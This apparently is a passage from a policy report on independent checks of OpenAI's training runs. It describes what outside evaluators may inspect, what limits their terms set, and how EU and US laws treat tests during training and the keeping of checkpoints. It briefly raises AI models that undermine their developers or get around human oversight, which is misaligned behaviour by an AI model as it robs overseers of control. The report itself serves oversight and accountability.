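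| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo and METR's work comes closest to inspecting successive checkpoints. One of the claims Apollo will assess is that training did not give the model a reason to undermine its developers. Inspecting only the finished model can't settle that, but examining checkpoints, training data and records of changes to the run might. METR can choose its own priorities within the run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed.

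Even so, thezvi argues that this falls well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired also see the terms as a retreat from the promise. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

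Who selects the checkpoints matters a great deal when training states are lost. If OpenAI chooses them after the run, it could leave out the ones that look worst, even without meaning to. The evaluators could avoid this by choosing from a complete list of hashes that the company committed to during training. They would also have more influence if they were present during the run. The published terms cover access and reporting, but not the power to stop training.

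### What the law requires

European rules come closest to requiring inspections during training. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to set trigger points, which may depend on time, training computation or the stage of development, and to run lighter tests at each one. They also agree to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable. A bad result could therefore stop a run, but the company chooses the trigger points and judges the risks itself.

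The Code also requires signatories to keep documents about the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, but it has no similar rule for the checkpoints they tested. So a regulator could read a test report from step 60,000 but might not have the checkpoint needed to repeat the test.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, and assess the risks of using their most advanced models internally. The law does not require tests at particular points in training. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended in 2026 to take a similar approach, takes effect in January 2027.

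OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company applies the Californian and European rules, has the same emphasis. The company's risk assessments cover models it has released and, in some cases, models in internal use that might get around human oversight.

The Californian law could still indirectly make inspections during training binding. If a developer promises in its published framework to run tests at certain points or to keep the checkpoints, it has to do so. If the framework doesn't mention checkpoints, the developer can probably delete every intermediate one without breaking this law.
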